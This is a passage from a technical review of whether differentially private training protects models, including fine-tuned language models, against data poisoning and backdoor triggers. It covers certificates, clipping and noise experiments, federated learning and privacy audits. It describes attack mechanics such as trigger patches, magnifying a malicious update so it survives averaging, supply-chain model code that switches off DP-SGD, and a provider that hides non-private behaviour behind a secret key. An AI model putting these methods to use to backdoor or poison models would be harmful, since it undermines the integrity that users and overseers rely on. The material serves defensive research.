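- **Harmless rare sessions and a simple rival.** Some unusual but normal sessions should stay in the training data, and the counting method should get the same task. If it finds the poison just as easily, the trigger is too obvious.

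Le and Zhang have already tried part of this design by adding abnormal sessions to the training data of DeepLog and similar models, at rates from 1% to 10%. They found that even a little contamination can make detection worse. Repeating their experiment with DP-SGD would test whether private training resists accidental contamination. The added faults share no trigger, so this wouldn't be a backdoor test, but it would be a useful comparison for one.

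The choice of k would matter even more with a backdoor. Du and colleagues got their best results from private models at k = 15 and 18, where the detector accepts an event as normal if it is among the 15 or 18 most likely of 29. At k = 18, an attacker would only have to move the chosen fault into the top 18, rather than the top 10 at k = 10. Clipping and noise might make the backdoor harder to learn, but the higher k would make it easier to use, and only a test with deliberately poisoned training data could show which effect is larger.

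## Later tests of differential privacy against poisoning

In Du and colleagues' digit experiment, poisoned images became easier to find and the backdoor almost stopped working. It is easy to treat these results as one finding and to assume that the privacy guarantee explains both. There are really three claims, which need different evidence:

- Private training makes poisoned records easier to detect.
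- Private training stops the model from learning the backdoor.
- The privacy guarantee certifies a limit on what a given number of poisoned records can do.

Most papers since 2019 test the second claim, and a smaller group works on the third.

### The certificate from group privacy

The third claim follows from the definition of differential privacy. Start with a clean training set D₀ and add c poisoned records one at a time, giving D₁, D₂ and so on up to D_c. Each set differs from the one before by a single record, so with δ = 0 each step can multiply the probability of any set S of trained models by at most e^ε. After c steps:

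Pr[M(D_c) ∈ S] ≤ e^(cε) × Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S]

Let S be the models that label a particular marked 3 as a 4, and suppose that private training on clean data produces such a model once in 1,000 runs. The guarantee also works in the other direction, so the probability of not getting the attacker's answer can fall by at most the same factor. With ε = 1, the two limits together allow the following:

| Poisoned records | Largest factor | Highest probability of the attacker's answer |
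|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 10 | About 22,000 | 99.995% |
| 600 | A number with 261 digits | Practically 100% |

The certificate gives a useful bound for one poisoned record but not for ten. It limits the attacker to about 40% with six records and 99.9% with seven.

A nonzero δ weakens the guarantee further. Oprea and Jagielski (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, give the extra term for c changed records as δ × (e^(cε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1). With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, this term adds 13 percentage points at ten records and exceeds 100% at thirteen. Altering an image in place also counts as two changes under Abadi and colleagues' definition, one removal and one addition, so the 600 altered digits count as 1,200 changes.

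Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) applied the same reasoning to the attacker's average result. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (Razmi, Lou and Xiong, 2023) restates the bound from that work. An attacker who wants to reduce some positive quantity can't use c poisoned records to push its expected value below e^(−cε) times the clean value. For example, if a clean model gets 98% of marked digits right, then with ε = 0.1 and ten poisoned records, the expected share is still at least 36%. Razmi and colleagues call the bound loose. An attack may still fail even when the bound is too weak to rule it out.

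### A tighter certificate

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives stronger guarantees from the same training. It certifies that the most common answer for a single test input stays the same even if an attacker adds or removes up to R training records and also changes the input by a limited amount. The method tracks the smallest valid δ for every ε instead of using one pair of values, so it loses less information when it combines thousands of training steps with noise added to the test input.

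Partition aggregation, one of the paper's two training methods, splits the training data into, say, 100 parts, trains a model on each and takes a vote. Each changed record affects only one part, so R changes can change at most R votes. If 80 models predict 7 and 20 predict 8, up to 29 changed records cannot alter the result. Withstanding 600 changes would require more than 1,200 parts even if the vote were unanimous, with fewer than 50 MNIST images in each.

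For DP-SGD, the paper notes that with enough noise, each training step behaves much like adding Gaussian noise of scale σ/γ, where γ is the chance that a record enters a batch. This gives a rough limit for the running example. If at least 99% of trained models agree on an answer, the certificate holds for

R < 2.33 × σ / (γ × √number of steps)

With σ = 10, batches of 200 digits and 60 epochs, R is about 52, or 26 images altered in place. This improves on simple group privacy, which gives 19 changes with an ε of about 0.2, but Du and colleagues altered 300 images even at their lowest poisoning rate.

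The paper plots certified accuracy, the share of test inputs whose answer is both correct and certified, as curves on MNIST and CIFAR-10. This share never rises as R grows, so the method has no single number of records that it tolerates and no single loss of accuracy. *Provable Robustness* lists lost accuracy and the need to train many models among its limitations. Showing with 95% confidence that at least 99% of models agree requires 299 models that all agree.

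A backdoor trigger changes the test input, so the limit on such changes also matters. One set of MNIST tests allows a change of length 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning four black corner pixels white is a change of length 2, ten times as large. A defender could instead certify the answer for the digit with the trigger against changes to the training data only. That would show that up to R poisoned records could not have determined the answer, but not that the digit would get the same answer without the trigger.

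The paper also corrects an earlier DP-SGD certificate whose analysis did not account for how the possible effect on a training step grows with R. Certified results from different papers may not be comparable if the papers account for this growth differently.

### Clipping, noise and attack success

The experimental studies report protection against far more poison than any certificate covers, so something other than the certified guarantee must explain most of that protection. Hong and colleagues varied the clipping bound and the noise separately, without calculating ε. Their defence experiments show when clipping is enough, though none of them used a trigger.

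In a one-shot attack, the attacker adds one correctly labelled training record to make a model misclassify one chosen test item. On Purchase-100, a set of shopping records in 100 classes, clipping alone cut the attack's success rate from 47% to 9%. On CIFAR-10 it cut the rate from 50% to 21%, but the model lost almost half its accuracy.

Clipping hardly helped when the attacker could add several records, because the effects of similar records in a batch can still add up after clipping. The attack on Purchase-100 succeeded at least 94% of the time at every clipping bound, though the average number of records it needed rose from about one to five. Noise stopped this attack, cutting success to 7% for one model, but that model lost 75% of its accuracy.

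Clipping also failed against an attack designed to reduce a linear model's overall accuracy. With 40% poison, the relative loss of accuracy was 18% without clipping and 22% with a clipping bound of 2. The poison consisted of thousands of copies of three images, and the model fitted those first. Against random label flipping at the same rate, clipping reduced the accuracy loss from 2.8% to 1.1%, and adding noise gave no further benefit.

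Oprea and Jagielski wanted to test privacy without clipping. They trained logistic regression models to tell threes from fives, using a method that adds a random term to the training objective. As ε grows, this method turns into ordinary training, so any difference comes from privacy. For each of 100 target images, they put five copies with the wrong label into the training data. They measured vulnerability as:

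(loss of the private model with poison − loss of the ordinary model without poison) / (loss of the ordinary model with poison − loss of the ordinary model without poison)

A perfect defence scores 0, and a model with no defence scores 1. The median private model scored 9 at ε = 2, 17 at ε = 1 and 27 at ε = 0.5, so stronger privacy (lower ε) made the result worse. Clipping without noise did better, with a median of 0.24 at the best of four clipping bounds, where the clipped model beat the ordinary one in 60% of cases.

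Private models score poorly partly because the baseline is an ordinary model. Suppose that poison raises the ordinary model's loss on the target from 0.01 to 0.11, while the private model's loss is 0.50 with or without poison. The private model scores 4.9, even though the poison did not affect it. Oprea and Jagielski defend this baseline because someone deciding whether to use privacy has to compare it with ordinary training. The baseline suits that decision, but measuring the poison's effect on private models requires a separate comparison of those models with and without poison. They also found that the images most affected by poison were those that private models most often got wrong anyway.

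Razmi and colleagues tested a trigger by putting a 4 × 4 patch on half of the training images in one class and relabelling those images as another class. Without a defence, the attack success rate was 100% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10. They also looked for the weakest level of privacy that kept the rate at or below 1% when only 10% of the class, or about 500 CIFAR-10 images, carried the patch.

| Method | ε | Clean accuracy |
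|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 2 | 88.67% |
| ALIBI, which adds noise to the labels | 2 | 89.53% |
| LP-2ST, which randomly changes some labels | 0.9 | 79.9% |
| PATE, without noise | Infinite | 85.02% |

The undefended model was 91.24% accurate. ALIBI and LP-2ST protect only the labels, so their ε is not comparable with DP-SGD's.

This is good evidence for the second claim, but not for the certificate. The researchers correctly call their results compatible with the bound, but a completely successful attack would also be compatible with it, because the group-privacy factor has 435 digits when ε = 2 and there are 500 records.

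Like partition aggregation, PATE splits the data among many "teacher" models. A student model learns from the teachers' votes, and a threshold removes images on which too few teachers agree. In the tests with half of the class poisoned, PATE gave the best combination of high accuracy and low attack success without any noise, and therefore without differential privacy. Here too, the splitting and the threshold explain the success.

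Adding more noise in DP-SGD lowered both accuracy and attack success. The effect of the clipping bound depended on the optimiser and learning rate. Razmi and colleagues chose their settings after seeing attack success rates, which a defender wouldn't know. Their appendix also names two different optimisers for DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, so a replication should try both.

### Federated learning

In federated learning, participants train on their own data and send only model updates to a server, which averages them. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2020) tested two kinds of differential privacy in this setting: local, where each participant runs DP-SGD, and central, where the server clips whole updates and adds noise to their total.

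One test divided EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, among 2,400 participants. In each round, the server picked 1% of them, including one attacker who had turned a corner pixel white in images and labelled them 0.

| Defence | Backdoor accuracy | Accuracy on ordinary digits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% |
| Clipping updates to 5 | 37% | About 90% |
| Clipping updates to 3 | 7% | About 90% |
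| Clipping to 5, with a little noise | 16% | About 90% |
| Local privacy, ε = 3 | 10% | 62% or 69% (the paper gives both) |
| Central privacy, ε = 3 | 6% | 78% |
| Central privacy, ε = 8 | 38% | 83% |

Naseri and colleagues conclude that both kinds of privacy defend better than clipping alone, but in their summary they compare them with the 37% result. Tighter clipping, which gave the 7% result, stopped the attack about as well as central privacy did and kept 12 more points of accuracy. Clipping works particularly well against this attack because the attacker magnifies the malicious update so that it survives averaging. With 24 equal participants in a round, the attacker has to multiply the update by about 24, and clipping removes the advantage this gives.

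Noise seems to add more protection on other data. On CIFAR-10, clipping cut backdoor accuracy from 90% to 26%, adding a little noise cut it to 14%, and central differential privacy at ε = 2.8 cut it to 8%, with ordinary accuracy at 78% instead of 84%. But the paper reports only one clipping bound for that comparison, and a tighter bound might have worked as well as adding noise.

Another weakness of local differential privacy is that an attacker can skip it. When only the honest participants used it, the backdoor became stronger than with no defence, presumably because the honest updates were weaker and noisier while the attacker's was unchanged.

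### Fine-tuned language models

*Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) used differential privacy against backdoors in text classifiers. Tests on large language models are more recent and still few. *Amulet* includes one on a 3-billion-parameter model. At ε = 1, DP-SGD suppressed the backdoor when there were few poisoned records, and accuracy fell by less than eight points.

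*Amulet* points out that the test has to cover several amounts of poison, because a single rate could make the defence look much better or worse than it is. With six poisoned records, the attack worked on only 17.4% of triggered inputs even without a defence, so there was little to suppress. The paper says the results follow the group-privacy bound. Protection does weaken as poison increases, as the bound implies, but the bound is too loose to predict the numbers. With six records and ε = 1, it would allow the probability of the attacker's answer to rise from 0.1% to 40%, more than the undefended attack's 17.4%.

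Two other papers use DP-SGD against attacks that steal fine-tuning data. In both, the backdoor comes from the downloaded model or its code rather than from poisoned training records, so they provide only indirect evidence about poisoning. They also show how much private fine-tuning can reduce accuracy.

*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) tested private fine-tuning on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. It sharply reduced the amount of data an attacker could extract, but accuracy on maths problems fell from 14.0% to 1.2% at ε = 4 and to 4.6% at ε = 100. An ε of 100 guarantees almost no privacy, yet extraction was still low. The simplest explanation is that the model had learned very little from the fine-tuning data, whether useful or secret. Measuring extraction from a non-private model that stops training at the same maths accuracy would test this.

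In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026), DP-SGD at ε = 4 reduced attack success to zero but also removed more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The defence is easy to avoid in this attack because the attacker supplies the model's code, which can detect DP-SGD and switch it off.

### Few tests of detection

None of these experiments repeats Du and colleagues' detection test. They measure attack success, the loss on a target, data extraction or certified accuracy, but not how well poisoned records can be detected. Hong and colleagues argue that a general defence should not depend on identifying poison, because well-made poison looks like clean data. The evidence for the first claim therefore still comes mainly from the 2019 results.

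When differentially private training prevents a backdoor, this is evidence that the poison can be detected mainly if the attack is dirty-label, because mislabeled examples that the model hasn't learned keep a high loss. In the one-shot attack on Purchase-100, the poisoned record has a correct label. Clipping can stop that record from changing the model without giving it an unusual loss, so a detector that relies on loss would miss it.

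Private training can also cause false alarms. Oprea and Jagielski use "friendly fire" to mean the damage a defence does to a model's performance on other data. Even without poison, 28% of private models at ε = 1 had a loss on the median MNIST target at least 0.1 higher than the ordinary model's. If private training also raises the loss on unusual clean records in the training set, a detector that ranks records by loss will flag them along with the poison.

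Noise may make detection harder in federated learning too. The server never sees the training records, so it can't rank them by loss and has to look for suspicious updates instead. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) studies backdoor attacks on differentially private federated learning and raises the concern that privacy noise can hide the statistical signs of a poisoned update. This doesn't contradict the digit results, because the defender here examines updates rather than the losses of individual records, but it does mean that we can't say in general that privacy helps detection.

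The researchers who ran these poisoning experiments know which records they altered, so they could repeat the detection test with little extra work by adding the loss ranking from the digit test to their results.

### Poison as a privacy audit

The group-privacy inequality is also useful in reverse. If a few planted records change a model more than the claimed ε allows, the claim is wrong. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) developed this use in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, with poisoning attacks designed to measure how much privacy DP-SGD gives in practice. An audit of this kind goes as follows:

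1. Choose c records to plant and an event to watch for, such as the model giving the planted answer to a trigger.
2. Train many models with the planted records and many without them, using fresh random numbers each time.
3. Count how often the event happens in each group. Call the two probabilities p₁ and p₀.
4. If δ = 0, calculate ln(p₁ / p₀) / c. The true ε can't be smaller than this.

Suppose an event happens in 450 of 500 models trained with one planted record, and in 50 of 500 trained without it. The estimate of ε is ln 9, or about 2.2. Using the lower end of the first 95% confidence interval and the upper end of the second gives about 1.9, so a claim of ε = 1 is false. With ten planted records and the same counts, the auditor could conclude only that ε is at least 0.19, because the difference that ε allows grows with the number of records. The best planted record is therefore one that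 the model learns reliably without other planted records. When δ is above zero, the auditor also has to allow for the extra δ term from group privacy.

The number of models limits how large an ε an audit can detect. Even if the event happened in all 500 models with the planted record and in none without it, the cautious estimate of ε would be only about 5, so the audit could not refute a claim of ε = 10 even if the training had no privacy at all. Passing an audit means that this attack didn't expose a violation, but a better one still might.

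There is a practical need for such checks. *GPM* (2025) describes several incidents in which faulty software weakened the promised privacy, and security patches to major privacy libraries followed. The paper then builds a deliberate version of the problem, a noise generator whose output looks properly random but can reveal any amount of private information to someone with a secret key. (The paper calls this a backdoor, but it leaks data and has no trigger in the model's inputs.)

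An audit that only submits datasets and examines the resulting models can't reliably catch deliberate cheating. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) proves that a dishonest provider can alter any private training method to break its privacy guarantee, and no practical audit of this kind can distinguish the altered version from the original. The proof uses secure digital signatures, which let the provider reserve the non-private behaviour for people who hold a secret key. An auditor without the key would see only properly private training, however many poisoned records they planted, so they would also need to inspect the training code and the source of its random noise.
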